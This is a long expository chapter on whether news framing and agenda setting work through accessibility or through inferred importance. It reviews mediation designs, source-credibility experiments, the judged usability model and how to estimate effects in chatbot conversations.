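### Measuring accessibility and importance

Response latencies are a noisy measure of accessibility, because how fast someone presses a key also depends on how quickly she reads and how tired or distracted she is. Random noise does not bias a, because it averages out between the two groups, but it shrinks b towards zero.

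Suppose the true b for accessibility is −0.5, but only 40 per cent of the variation in latencies among readers of the same summary reflects real differences in accessibility. If accessibility and importance are otherwise unrelated, the researcher will find a b of 0.4 × −0.5 = −0.2. She will then report an accessibility path of −0.1 instead of the true −0.25, and the remaining −0.15 will be counted as part of the direct effect. Timing each person on many words and averaging the results would reduce the problem.

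Importance ratings have a different weakness, which tends to make the path through importance look stronger than it is. A resident may turn against the plan because the stops are dark and only then, when asked, rate safety as very important to justify her judgement. If every resident did this, the regressions would still show the summary raising importance and importance lowering the judgement, even though importance had caused nothing. The researcher cannot tell from the regressions which came first, so she has to assume an order or find other evidence for it. Asking about importance before asking for the judgement only partly solves this, because people may make up their minds while they read.

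Importance ratings are also measured in the same way as the outcome, on a rating scale. Someone who tends to pick the ends of a scale will give extreme answers about both safety and the bus, which can create a correlation between the two ratings. Latencies don't get this boost. A study that compares a short reaction-time task with a rating scale is therefore likely to favour inferred importance somewhat, even if both mechanisms contribute equally.

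The measurements also interfere with one another. Asking how important safety is brings safety to mind, which may speed up responses in the next reaction-time task and influence the judgement that follows. Reacting to words about assault and darkness may lead a resident to rate safety as more important. Because both groups answer the same questions, these reminders may erase a real difference between them. If everyone has just spent a minute on words about safety, the topic is no longer much more accessible to those whose summary led with it.

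Researchers can randomise the order of the questions and see whether the results change. They can also measure accessibility in one random group and importance in another, but then they can't compare the two mediators in a single regression. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018) make a more basic objection in *Analyzing causal mechanisms in survey experiments*, arguing that measuring a mediator "breaks" the experimental design because it brings non-random data into a study whose main strength was random assignment. They propose survey experiments that keep more of that strength.

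### Changing the mediator

When a study has not randomised the mediator, researchers often turn to a pair of experiments. The first tests whether the summary makes safety seem more important. The second randomises how important safety seems and tests whether that increases opposition to the bus. Even if both average effects are positive, they do not prove that the summary increased opposition by making safety seem more important.

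Imai and colleagues construct a population in which the opposite happens. If that population were the residents, the summary would not change how important 60 per cent of them think safety is, though they would oppose the plan if they came to think it important. For another 30 per cent, the summary would make safety seem important, and because they think a night bus is safer than walking home, they would drop their opposition. The last 10 per cent also think the bus is safer, but they would react against the summary, decide that safety is unimportant, and so come to oppose the plan.

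On average, the summary raises importance (0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2) and importance raises opposition (0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2). Yet the summary lowers opposition by 0.2 through importance, because 30 per cent of residents stop opposing the bus and only 10 per cent start. This happens because the summary changes the sense of importance only among residents whose opposition falls when importance rises.

The parallel design keeps both experiments but varies the summary in each. As Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto describe it, the researcher splits the sample at random. In one half, she randomises only the summary. In the other, she also sets the mediator, for instance by telling residents that transport experts regard safety as either the main issue or a minor one. The first half gives the total effect, −1.0. If the safety-first summary still lowers judgements by 0.8 in the second half, where importance is fixed,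 the remaining −0.2 is the effect through importance.

This subtraction assumes that being told safety matters has the same effect as concluding it from a summary, and that being told this changes only how important people think safety is. The second assumption is doubtful here, since the experts' opinion also brings safety to mind and may suggest that something is wrong with the bus stops.

Second, importance must have the same effect on each person's judgement whichever summary she reads. In the weighted-sum model, this assumption fails whenever a summary changes both weights and beliefs. Raising the weight of safety from 0.5 to 0.7 lowered the resident's judgement by 1.0 when she rated safety at −2. If the summary also persuades her that the stops are dark, so that she rates safety at −4, the same change in weight lowers her judgement by 1.4.

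A physical mediator can be much easier to control, as in a neuroscience study by Daria Knoch and colleagues of how people respond to fair and unfair offers of money. The researchers used magnetic pulses to alter activity in a region at the front of the brain. Everyone wore the same apparatus and nobody knew whether it was on, so participants could not react to the manipulation itself. The pulses still had less effect after fair offers than after unfair ones, which violates the second assumption.

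Researchers can't directly set how important something seems to a person in this way, so Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto also propose encouragement designs. The researcher randomly gives some people a nudge that tends to change the mediator without fixing its value. A subtle nudge is less likely to affect the judgement in other ways, but the results apply only to people who respond to it. This design suits accessibility better than importance because a researcher can bring safety to mind without making any claim about it. Joanne Miller did this for political issues with a word puzzle.

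### Blocking a route

A researcher can also try to stop the summary from affecting a mediator, instead of trying to change the mediator itself. To block inferred importance, she adds a note telling half the residents in each group that a computer put the points in random order. Without the note, the two summaries produce judgements 1.0 apart. If inferred importance really accounts for −0.6 of the effect, the gap should shrink to 0.4 with the note. If it accounts for only −0.2, the gap should still be 0.8.

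This design needs no importance ratings, so rationalised ratings can't distort the result. Residents do have to notice and believe the note, which the researcher can check at the end by asking them how the order was chosen. The note must also not affect the other routes to their judgements. If it makes the assistant look careless, residents may doubt what the assistant says about the lighting, and the gap will shrink because their beliefs changed less.

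The researcher can also block much of the accessibility route by asking everyone to think about safety, convenience and noise before giving a judgement. She can block the belief-change route by giving both groups the same detailed facts about the lighting beforehand. If a block works and the effect remains, the effect cannot depend entirely on the blocked route.

The main drawback is that the researcher needs a larger sample, because they are now estimating a difference between two differences. With 100 residents in each of the four groups and a standard deviation of 2 points in their judgements, the standard error of the change in the gap is 0.4, so a change of 0.6 could easily be due to chance. With 400 in each group, the standard error falls to 0.2, which is small enough to detect a change of 0.6 but not one of 0.2.

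### When every user gets a different conversation

So far, everyone in a group has read the same text. Chatbot users read different texts, because what each user reads depends on what they type. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, illustrate the problem with a therapist and an internet troll, both randomly assigned to a chatbot instructed to be uncivil. The therapist calms the conversation down and has a fairly polite exchange, while the troll escalates it into a vicious one.

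The night bus example has the same problem. Suppose the city compares a chatbot told to stress safety with one told to stress convenience. A resident who was once followed home asks about assaults, and her conversation is soon almost entirely about safety. Another resident asks only about timetables. The content of a conversation therefore depends partly on the resident. If residents whose conversations focused on safety oppose the plan more, that may be because worried people both ask about safety and dislike the bus.

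Fresh and Shin therefore ask researchers to decide which effect they want to estimate before they design the study. A precisely defined effect is called an estimand, and a conversation has several.

| Effect | Question about the bus chatbot | What the researcher randomises | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | What if the city's chatbot has instructions to stress safety instead of convenience? | The chatbot's instructions | The result averages over very different conversations |
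| Opening message | What if it begins with safety? | The first message | The result includes everything that follows from the opening |
| Later message | What if its fourth reply stresses safety, after the same conversation so far? | That reply | Hardly any two conversations are the same up to that point |
| Feature | What does stress on safety do, apart from tone, length and facts? | The stress alone, if possible | Features of a text come bundled together |
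| Dosage | What does repeated stress on safety do? | The amount of stress | Bundling again, at every turn |

Fresh and Shin also list the effect of assignment to a condition, which may combine several of these, such as an opening message and a set of instructions. Random assignment identifies both that effect and the policy effect fairly directly, provided the chatbot stays the same throughout the study. If it learns from earlier users, or its developer updates it halfway through, later participants receive a different treatment.

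A city choosing between two chatbots may need to know only the policy effect, but testing a theory of emphasis requires knowing the effect of a particular feature. A chatbot instructed to stress safety may also write longer replies, sound more alarmed and mention more facts about crime, and the policy effect includes the influence of all of these.

Researchers can target the feature more directly by randomising later in the conversation. At the third turn, for example, the system could choose at random between a reply that stresses safety and one that stresses convenience, whatever the resident has said so far. Her earlier messages then can't affect which reply she gets, but they can still affect how she understands it. The same sentence about dark stops may reassure someone who has just described a bad experience and irritate someone who asked about fares. The result also applies only to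 the points where the researcher intervened. Researchers can also limit the chatbot, or both sides, to a fixed menu of messages so that the same conversation occurs many times. This makes the exchanges easier to analyse but less like real conversations.

If the researcher can randomise only the instructions, she can use them as an instrument, meaning a randomly assigned influence on how much the conversation stresses safety. If the safety chatbot mentions safety five times on average, the other chatbot mentions it twice, and the average judgement is 0.6 lower with the safety chatbot, the estimated effect is −0.6 divided by three additional mentions, or −0.2 per mention. This calculation is valid only if the instructions affect judgement solely through those mentions, an assumption the alarmed tone would violate. It also assumes that the safety instructions never reduce the number of mentions,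 but some residents may change the subject when a chatbot keeps raising safety. Even if these assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to people whose conversations the instructions changed.

Mediation adds further assumptions to these. The chatbot's instructions influence the conversation, which can in turn influence both a resident's importance rating and her judgement, so ordinary adjustment cannot account for what happened in it. Fresh and Shin add that a person's own messages can change her views, so a resident who types out an argument against the bus may persuade herself. This cannot happen when she only reads a fixed summary.

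Blocking designs avoid much of this difficulty. The researcher randomises the chatbot's instructions and, separately, whether users see a note saying that chance decided which topic the chatbot would stress. If the instructions have a much smaller effect among users who saw the note, inferred importance probably produced part of that effect. The note may also change what users type, and the comparison would include any effect of that change. But the researcher compares only the average judgements of four random groups, and doesn't have to sort users by what they said.

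## What happened when accessibility and importance were measured side by side?

Taking emphasis as a sign of importance can be reasonable or gullible, depending on how writers decide what to stress. If they usually lead with the main issue, a reader can infer it from the order of a summary even when no sentence identifies it.

### Why emphasis can be evidence

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the standard account of such inferences in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating by being truthful, relevant and about as informative as they need, and that they interpret remarks to fit this assumption. Suppose a woman asks a friend whether to take the night bus, and the friend replies that the stops are dark. She will hear advice against the bus, although the friend has only described the stops. If a summary of the bus plan is mostly about safety,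 she can similarly infer that safety is a large part of the matter.

People rely less on this inference when they think nobody chose the information. In 1991, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked participants to read a description of a man and estimate how likely he was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. Participants relied on the description less if they believed a computer had assembled it at random from psychologists' notes than if they believed a psychologist had written it. Both groups read the same words, so the same stereotype of engineers presumably came to mind.

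Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003) found that even the choice between logically equivalent descriptions can convey information. People were more likely to call a cup "half full" if it had started empty, and "half empty" if it had started full. Listeners made matching guesses about the cup's history. Speakers were also more likely to describe a new medical treatment by its survival rate if more patients survived with it than with the old one.

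Sher and McKenzie (2006) used the term "information leakage" for what a speaker's choice of frame reveals to a listener. They gave participants one full cup and one empty cup, had them pour half the water from one into the other, and then asked for either the half-full or the half-empty cup. Both cups now held the same amount, but participants tended to treat the one that had started empty as the half-full one. Sher and McKenzie count two frames as equivalent in information only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. By that standard, learning can contribute to framing effects even when the two descriptions are logically equivalent. For example, "200 people will be saved" may suggest that saving 200 is a good result, which "400 people will die" does not.

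A writer choosing what to emphasise has far more freedom than one choosing between "half full" and "half empty", so the choice can reveal more. How much a reader should learn from it follows from Bayes' rule:

odds that safety is the main issue, after reading = odds before × (chance of leading with safety if it is the main issue ÷ chance of leading with safety if it is not)

Suppose the resident thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that safety is the main issue in the bus plan, and then sees a summary that leads with safety.

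| What she believes about the source | Leads with safety if it is the main issue | Leads with safety if it is not | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It selects carefully | 90% | 30% | 67% |
| It is as likely to select at random as carefully | 70% | 40% | 54% |
| It selects at random | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| It tends to distract from the main issue | 30% | 60% | 25% |

She should therefore ignore emphasis on safety from a source that chooses what to emphasise at random, and from one that always leads with safety because fear attracts readers. If she thinks a source is emphasising safety to distract her, she should think safety less important.

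The accessibility account doesn't predict this, because every version of the summary mentions safety first. But a reader capable of this reasoning may still answer a survey with whatever comes to mind. Researchers have to measure both accessibility and importance to find out what people actually do with political news.

### Two reports of a Klan rally

The best-known attempt is Nelson, Clawson and Oxley's *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (1997). In the first experiment, participants watched one of two local news stories about a Ku Klux Klan rally. One treated the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a disruption of public order. People who saw the free-speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. A second experiment, which presented the frames through a simulated electronic news service, replicated the findings.

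Nelson and colleagues measured how accessible each idea was with response latencies and how important people thought it was with ratings. If the stories worked through accessibility, people who saw the free-speech version should have responded relatively faster to ideas about free speech, and people who saw the other version should have responded relatively faster to ideas about public order. The researchers found no such difference. The stories did change how important participants thought public order was, and the analysis indicated that this change explained the difference in tolerance.

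If emphasis leaves accessibility unchanged, it cannot change judgements through accessibility. But an experiment may fail to detect a small change in accessibility, and these stories may have been unlikely to cause a large one. The articles adapted from the second experiment for *On the Limits of Framing Effects* (Druckman, 2001) show why. Both versions report that courts have upheld the Klan's right to speak, that its rallies have led to violent clashes, that thrown rocks have injured bystanders, and that controlling the crowds usually takes a large police force. The versions differ in their headline, opening question, final paragraph and photograph. A reader of either version has just read about both free speech and violence, so both ideas should come to mind easily.

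The result is therefore good evidence that emphasis can change judgements when people have both sides of a question in mind. This is common, since most news reports and summaries mention more than one consideration. The experiment is weaker evidence about messages that leave one side out entirely, because they could make one consideration much more accessible than the others.

### The same words from another source

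Druckman varied the source of a frame instead of measuring accessibility. This also separates the two accounts, because only inferred importance requires people to trust the source. He assigned sources at random, after asking a separate group which ones they considered knowledgeable and trustworthy. He didn't want to ask the participants themselves, because those asked before reading the frame might follow it just to be consistent with their answer, and those asked afterwards might call the source credible because they agreed with the frame.

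His first experiment was about federal aid to the poor. Of the 264 students who took part in some stage of it, 210 read a short text supposedly from the website of either Colin Powell, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or Jerry Springer, a talk-show host. The text said that Congress might increase or decrease aid. One version stressed that more aid would help people in need, and the other that it would increase government spending. Neither version gave Powell's or Springer's position. On five-point scales, the separate group had rated Powell 3.68 for knowledge and 3.41 for trustworthiness, and Springer 2.28 and 2.00.

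Students who read Powell's humanitarian version favoured more aid than those who read his version about spending. The difference between Springer's two versions was much smaller and could easily have arisen by chance. In the second experiment, about a Klan rally, emphasis affected tolerance when the article appeared to come from the *New York Times* but not from the *National Enquirer*.

In both experiments, some participants also rated how important several ideas had been to their thinking about the issue. The table shows how these ratings differed between the two versions from the credible source, Powell or the *Times*. Druckman tested only for differences in the direction he predicted, which halves the p-values, so the table gives two-sided values instead.

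| Idea | More important after | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| The well-being of the poor | The humanitarian version | 0.09 |
| People should fend for themselves | The spending version | 0.14 |
| The amount of government spending | No significant difference | – |
| Opposing racism and prejudice | The public-safety version | 0.04 |
| Free speech | The free-speech version | 0.19 |
| Campus safety | No significant difference | – |

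The significant changes only partly match what inferred importance would predict. Neither Powell's text about spending nor the *Times* article about safety made its own topic seem more important. The clearest change was in the importance of opposing racism, which rose from 5.61 to 6.67 on a seven-point scale, although the safety article emphasised violence. Druckman suggests that people associate public safety with protection from racism, and that opposing racism conflicts with free speech. He also points out that most participants rated safety as very important whichever version they read, which left little room for an increase. These explanations are plausible, but he offered them after seeing the results, and Nelson and colleagues had found that the importance of public order did change.

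The mediation analysis for *Times* readers has the same feature. In standardised units, the total effect of the frame on tolerance was about 0.34. Multiplying Druckman's coefficients gives an indirect effect of 0.19 through the importance of opposing racism and 0.08 through the importance of free speech. This leaves little direct effect, but all these figures are imprecise because they come from only 36 readers.

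The evidence that the source's credibility mattered is also weaker than the two sets of results suggest. A significant effect for Powell and an insignificant one for Springer do not establish that the two effects differ. If answers varied about as much in every group, the Powell effect was larger than the Springer effect by only 1.2 standard errors, and the *Times* effect was larger than the *Enquirer* effect by 1.5. Combining the two experiments gives a p-value of about 0.06, so credibility probably mattered, but there is still reasonable doubt.

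At the end of the experiment, 82 per cent of *Enquirer* readers correctly recalled how their article had framed the rally, compared with 78 per cent of *Times* readers. This makes it less likely that the article failed to influence *Enquirer* readers' opinions because they did not take it seriously enough to read it. But remembering an article's angle when asked is not the same as having the idea come readily to mind during a judgement, so this is only indirect evidence about accessibility.

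In the first experiment, Druckman also checked whether the frames had changed beliefs, an effect that could also depend on trust. He asked whether more aid would be good or bad for poor people's well-being and for the government's budget, modelling the questions on a 1999 study by Nelson and Oxley. Powell's two versions produced no significant difference in either answer, but only 41 people answered these questions about his text, so a moderate change in belief could have gone unnoticed. Rune Slothuus later examined belief change too.

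Springer's text did affect beliefs, but in an unexpected direction. Readers of his spending version rated the effect of more aid on the budget more favourably than readers of his humanitarian version did. Druckman suggests that people may do the opposite of what an untrustworthy source implies. The reader in the last row of the Bayesian table, who suspects a source of distracting her, reasons similarly.

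Trust can also depend on the reader's relationship to the source. *Who Said What?*, a later paper on source cues in issue frames, finds that it matters whether the source and the audience share an identity, though its support for this was mixed when people encountered competing frames at the same time. A shared identity might lead readers to infer that what the source emphasizes is important, because the source seems better informed about what matters to people like them, or it might make them want to agree with the source without any such inference.

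### Knowledgeable viewers who trust the news

Joanne Miller and Jon Krosnick (2000) compared accessibility and importance as explanations for media priming, in a paper subtitled *Politically Knowledgeable Citizens Are Guided by a Trusted Source*. Their laboratory experiments resembled the New Haven studies. According to Wikisum's *Miller and Krosnick*, a set of old graduate-student notes whose host does not vouch for their accuracy, all viewers watched the same set of news stories, but some also saw prominent stories about drugs, immigration or crime. The viewers then evaluated President Clinton's overall performance and his handling of the issue.

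Unlike the New Haven researchers, Miller and Krosnick measured both how accessible an issue was and how important viewers thought it was for the nation. Coverage made the issue more accessible, but this did not explain why it counted for more in ratings of Clinton. Perceived national importance did, although only among viewers who knew a good deal about politics and trusted the media. These viewers seem to have concluded from the coverage that the issue was a serious national problem, and then given it more weight in judging the president.

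The New Haven researchers had suggested nearly the opposite, that agenda setting works automatically on people who know little about politics, while knowledgeable viewers argue with the news. Miller and Krosnick's results suggest that knowledgeable viewers' reactions depend on trust. Someone who knows how newsrooms work can see a lead story as an editor's judgement about what matters. She will give the issue more weight if she trusts that judgement, but otherwise she knows enough to argue against it. Averaging over all knowledgeable viewers would hide both reactions.

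However, knowledge and trust were not randomly assigned. Knowledgeable viewers who trust the media may also watch more attentively or connect a policy with the president more easily. The explanation also holds only for people who score high on both traits, so the evidence for it comes from only part of an already modest laboratory sample. Druckman's experiments complement this work because he randomised the source, but he did not measure accessibility.

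General trust in the media may also be the wrong kind of trust to measure. A viewer can believe every word of a crime report and still think that the station led with it because crime attracts an audience. She then has no reason to infer from the story's prominence that crime is important. Raymond Pingree and Elizabeth Stoycheff (2013) therefore focused on gatekeeping trust, the belief that journalists select stories by judging which problems are most important.

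They also separated two ways coverage can make an issue seem important. In agenda cueing, people respond to the mere fact that the news is covering it. In agenda reasoning, they respond to the reasons the story gives, such as the number of victims or the cost of doing nothing. Agenda cueing depended on gatekeeping trust, which let people use prominence as a shortcut and leave it to journalists to weigh up the country's problems. Agenda reasoning involves learning or belief change, since a viewer who hears how many people a problem affects now knows something about the problem itself.

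Mistrust is also relevant outside the laboratory. *The Consequences of Mistrust in the News Media* (Tsfati, 2002) treated scepticism towards the media as a possible influence on how strongly coverage affects its audience. In 2003, Tsfati reported that agenda setting was weaker among people who distrusted the media. However, sceptics may also choose different news sources, so they may have seen less of the coverage he studied.

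### Does dependence on trust rule out accessibility?

In a 2006 passage that Lee and McLeod quote, Takeshita complained that the accessibility account treats agenda setting as "an almost mindless, mechanical response". The results on trust count against that version of the account, but less strongly against one in which people check accessible thoughts before using them.

Suppose both the *Times* and the *Enquirer* make readers think of violence at the rally, but only *Times* readers let the thought influence their answer. *Enquirer* readers notice where it came from and set it aside. Accessibility would then help explain the *Times* readers' answers, even though nobody inferred from the article that safety was important. Trust would matter because it determines whether people correct for the influence, not because it gives them a reason to weigh safety differently.

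The two explanations predict different results for distracted readers. On the accessibility account, readers must make an effort to correct for the *Enquirer* article's influence. Someone who has to remember an eight-digit number while answering should find this harder, so the article should begin to affect her opinion. On the inference account, she has no new reason to treat the tabloid's emphasis as informative, so the article should still have little effect. If the inference itself takes effort, the *Times* article should also lose some of its influence. Druckman's participants were not distracted in this way, so his results fit both explanations.

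The close agreement between the *Enquirer* groups is somewhat hard to explain by correction. Their average tolerance differed by only 0.06 points on a seven-point scale, so readers would have had to remove almost exactly as much influence as the article had on them. People who try to correct for a bias can easily remove too little or too much. But with 17 readers in each group, the similarity could be a coincidence.

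Critics also object that these studies measured the mediators without manipulating them, and that response latencies are less reliable than importance ratings. The second objection is stronger against Miller and Krosnick's result than against Nelson and colleagues'. Miller and Krosnick did not find the expected link from accessibility to judgement, and noisy latencies shrink the estimate of that link. With better measurement, accessibility might have explained some of the added weight. Nelson and colleagues found no effect of the story on accessibility, and noise does not shrink the estimate of that earlier link in the same way.

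The importance ratings also have a problem, because "importance" meant different things in different studies. Druckman asked participants how important each idea was when they thought about the decision, which is close to asking how much weight they gave it. A participant who relied on free speech only because it came to mind first might truthfully say it was important in her thinking, and her answer would then look like evidence against accessibility. Miller and Krosnick asked how important an issue was for the nation, which is closer to the conclusion viewers are supposed to draw from the news.

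Participants may also have adjusted their importance ratings to fit opinions they had already formed. Druckman lists the opinion question before the ratings, and if people answered in that order, they had just stated a position when they rated importance. Among *Enquirer* readers, those who thought it more important to oppose racism were less tolerant of the rally, even though the frame had changed neither their ratings nor their opinions. Ratings and opinions can therefore be correlated for reasons other than emphasis, such as long-held values or a wish to appear consistent.

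Experiments that manipulate accessibility instead of measuring it would avoid most of these difficulties.

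## Does an issue gain weight when it is merely brought to mind?

A word puzzle can make people think of crime without giving them any information about it. The puzzle contains no claim that crime is rising, and no editor has put crime ahead of other news. If accessibility alone makes an issue seem important, people who have just searched a grid for words about crime should be more likely to call crime the country's main problem.

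### Puzzles instead of news

Joanne Miller tested this idea in 2007. A pilot test confirmed that a word-search puzzle made the issue it featured more accessible. She compared people who did the puzzle with people who read news stories, some of which described the crime rate as high and others as low. According to Lee and McLeod, agenda setting occurred only among those who read the stories, and the negative emotions the stories aroused explained the effect. McCombs and Stroud (2014), in *Psychology of Agenda-Setting Effects*, report that Miller ran two laboratory experiments with different measures of accessibility, and that accessibility did not explain the effect in either.

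Using two kinds of story was useful because reading that crime is low also brings crime to mind. If accessibility were all that mattered, both kinds should have made crime seem more important. But Lee and McLeod cite Miller's work as evidence that people are less likely to name an issue as the most important problem when the news describes it as resolved or no longer significant.

The role of emotion is evidence against accessibility, but it doesn't clearly support inferred importance. A reader alarmed by a report of high crime may call crime a serious problem because of what the report told her, regardless of how prominently the newspaper displayed it. Emotion is also a measured mediator, so a hidden influence such as existing worry about crime could explain the result.

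Francesca Carpentier reported a similar experiment in 2014 that compared a news story, a crossword related to the issue and a control condition. According to Lee and McLeod, accessibility rose whichever type of material people received, but agenda setting occurred only when a news story discussed the issue.

In *Beyond the Notion of Accessibility Bias*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2020) studied agenda setting and media priming together in two experiments, one about crime and one about North Korea. They ran the North Korea experiment before tensions began to ease around the 2018 Winter Olympics. They concluded that a change in accessibility was not enough to produce either effect, and that the main explanation was message content that presented the issue as a matter of public concern.

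The order of their questions provides another small test. Some participants named the country's most important problem before evaluating the president, and others did so afterwards. Those who had just rated the president's handling of crime presumably had crime in mind when they named the most important problem. Yet in the crime experiment, the order made no detectable difference to how many people named crime (p = 0.91). The order also made no significant difference in the North Korea experiment (p = 0.19).

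These comparisons were imprecise because the experiments were small, with roughly 70 people in the first and 150 in the second. In the North Korea experiment, for example, the president's average rating was 28.2 among people who named the most important problem first and 21.2 among people who evaluated him first. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 16, so question order could have had a considerable effect without producing a statistically significant result.

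### Clinton and the Gulf War

Evidence from real news coverage is also useful, because few people learn about politics through puzzles. President Clinton's affair with Monica Lewinsky and the campaign to remove him from office dominated the news in 1998. The scandal received far more attention than the economy, and the coverage was mostly bad for him. Yet his approval stayed high and even rose slightly. It should have fallen if people judged him by whatever came to mind most easily.

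Shah, Watts and colleagues (2002), in *News Framing and Cueing of Issue Regimes*, modelled Clinton's approval from January 1993 to March 1999 using opinion polls, a content analysis of major news media and monthly figures for disposable income. They divided scandal coverage into stories about Clinton's behaviour, conservative attacks on him, and liberals' criticism of those attacks. They concluded that his support held up partly because the public reacted against what looked like an attempt by conservatives to gain political advantage.

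This is weak evidence against accessibility, although Lee and McLeod treat it as indirect evidence. Accessibility affects how much a consideration counts, not whether it counts for or against someone. A voter who thought about the scandal constantly might have seen it mainly as an attempt by Clinton's opponents to exploit a private matter. The scandal would then have carried great weight in her judgement and raised her opinion of him. Or she might have thought the affair important but irrelevant to how well he was doing his job, a distinction that Shah and colleagues discuss.

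Other explanations don't involve the scandal coverage. John Zaller, whose theory of survey answers relies on what comes to mind, suggested in 1998 that Clinton's record of prosperity, domestic security and moderate policies had anchored opinion. Shah and colleagues doubt that the public simply ignored the scandal, because approval of congressional Republicans fell during it, most sharply at the height of the impeachment.

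Althaus and Kim (2006), in *Priming Effects in Complex Information Environments*, tracked media priming day by day during the Persian Gulf crisis of 1990–91 and found that the volume of coverage alone could not explain it. As Lee and McLeod describe the results, news coverage made closely related considerations about the crisis similarly accessible, but the influence of those considerations on ratings of President George H. W. Bush changed by different amounts and in different directions. These changes followed the tone of the coverage more closely than its volume.

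In a 2005 study of the Gulf War, Y. M. Kim found a similar mismatch. Most coverage favoured military action, but people's attitudes towards a diplomatic solution influenced their ratings of the president more than their attitudes towards military action did.

These findings do not rule out accessibility either. Althaus and Kim found that both recent and cumulative exposure to news contributed to media priming, as accessibility research would predict. They attribute the remaining influence to applicability, but Lee and McLeod object that Althaus and Kim's definition of applicability includes judged usability. Using other field data from the 2004 presidential campaign, Malhotra and Krosnick found no consistent support for the "dosage hypothesis" that more exposure to news about an issue produces more priming.

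Accessibility is also hard to measure in a survey. McCombs and Stroud describe a 2002 study by Sei-Hill Kim, Dietram Scheufele and James Shanahan of a proposed development in a small American city. People who read more of the local newspaper found aspects of the plan more accessible, but the aspects that the newspaper emphasised were not the most accessible. The newspaper heavily emphasised the risk of flooding, yet this was the least accessible of the six aspects among regular readers. The researchers treated an aspect as accessible if few respondents answered "don't know" or gave a neutral answer when asked how likely it was. This measure can mislead, because a resident might think of flooding at once and still have no idea whether it will happen.

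### The judged usability model

Lee and McLeod argue that a consideration must be usable as well as active before it can influence a judgement. They suppose that the news covers a president's habit of cheating at golf. People might recall this easily, but few would call it a national problem or mark down his performance because of it. The judged usability model expresses this in two formulas:

judgement = (usability₁ × evaluation₁) + (usability₂ × evaluation₂) + …

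usability = importance × relevance

Importance is how much a consideration deserves attention in itself, and relevance is how closely it is connected to the judgement being made. Lee and McLeod illustrate this with someone deciding whether to buy a Japanese car. She may regard Japan's war crimes in the Second World War as important but irrelevant to her choice. A cargo net is relevant because she would use it, but she may not think it important. The model multiplies importance by relevance, so a consideration has no influence if either is zero.

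The buyer also needs an evaluation, such as that the car's fuel economy is good, and some confidence in that evaluation. Lee and McLeod expect people who are unsure of an evaluation to look for another basis for their judgement. For example, someone who cannot decide when human life begins may base her view of abortion law on something else.

The model's most distinctive prediction is that mentioning a consideration can reduce its weight. Suppose the resident judging the night bus gives safety and convenience an importance of 0.8 each and considers both fully relevant, so each has a usability of 0.8. Rescaling these figures to add up to 1 gives each consideration a weight of 0.5. She rates safety −2 and convenience +3, so her judgement is +0.5.

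She then reads that people already wait for taxis at these stops late at night, so the danger there will be about the same with or without the bus. She still thinks the stops are dangerous, but safety's relevance to the bus decision falls from 1 to 0.25, and its usability falls from 0.8 to 0.2. The weights are now 0.2 for safety and 0.8 for convenience, so her judgement rises to 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × 3 = +2.0. If accessibility alone set the weights, a passage about dangerous stops should have given safety more weight and lowered her judgement.

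Lee and McLeod use the term reverse agenda setting for news coverage making people less likely to name an issue as the country's main problem, and reverse priming for coverage reducing the issue's influence on how people evaluate politicians. They say journalists can produce these effects by omitting an issue, distracting the audience with others, or trivialising it. Accessibility can explain the effects of omission and distraction, because people may not think of an issue that the news leaves out or crowds out. Trivialisation is a better test of whether accessibility explains the effects, because journalists have to mention an issue to trivialise it, which should bring it to mind.

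One of their examples is a 2015 column by the economist Paul Krugman about the Keystone XL oil pipeline. He accepted that building it would create jobs but argued that they would replace less than 5 per cent of the jobs lost to federal spending cuts. A reader who agrees with him may have jobs in mind and still give them little weight when judging the pipeline. The example only illustrates the prediction. Miller's finding about issues described as resolved comes closer to testing it, although such a description may also change what people believe about the issue.

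An experiment by John Geer shows that accessibility may also help reduce the weight people give an issue. In 1991, he gave people an article about President Bush's handling of an issue they considered important, unimportant or irrelevant, then asked for their reasons for voting for or against him. Lee and McLeod report that articles about unimportant or irrelevant issues did not lead people to cite those issues, but did make them less likely to cite important ones. Reading about another topic probably made the important issues less likely to come to mind, rather than persuading people that those issues no longer mattered.

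The model is hard to refute unless researchers measure usability separately. If an accessible issue has no influence, a defender can always say that people judged it unusable. For a fair test, researchers would ask one group how important and relevant each consideration is, then use the answers to predict which considerations gain weight when another group reads a message that mentions them.

### Accessibility may still be necessary

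The puzzle experiments suggest that making an issue more accessible is not enough by itself to produce agenda setting. Greater accessibility could still be necessary, in which case a news story would have no effect unless it made the issue more accessible. It could also contribute to the effect without being necessary.

In an invented example, people name crime as the country's main problem only if they think of it and then judge it important enough. A puzzle that mentions crime makes them more likely to think of it, while a news story about crime also makes them more likely to judge it important enough.

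| What people see | Crime comes to mind | They judge it important enough, having thought of it | They name crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about crime | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| A puzzle about crime | 70% | 40% | 28% |
| A news story about crime | 70% | 80% | 56% |
| The same story, if it left accessibility unchanged | 50% | 80% | 40% |

The puzzle adds 8 percentage points and the story adds 36. If the story did not make crime more accessible, it would add only 20, so accessibility accounts for 16 of the 36 points. Accessibility contributes more with the story than with the puzzle because, after the story, more of the people who think of crime consider it important. A researcher who looked only at the puzzle would therefore underestimate how much accessibility contributes to the effect of news.

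With 50 people in each group, she would have about a 15 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant difference between the puzzle and the control condition, compared with about a 98 per cent chance of detecting the story's effect. She would need about 440 people in each group to raise the puzzle's chance to 80 per cent. A null result for a puzzle in a small experiment is therefore good evidence that accessibility alone doesn't have a large effect, but it could easily miss a small one.

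The puzzle may also be a weaker treatment than the news. Even if a check shows that accessibility rose in both conditions, it may have risen less or faded sooner after the puzzle. One puzzle brings an issue to mind for a few minutes, while viewers in the New Haven experiments saw several days of stories. A puzzle may also bring to mind words about crime without bringing to mind crime as a national problem or the president's responsibility for it. Finally, people may notice that the puzzle is about crime and discount the topic when they answer.

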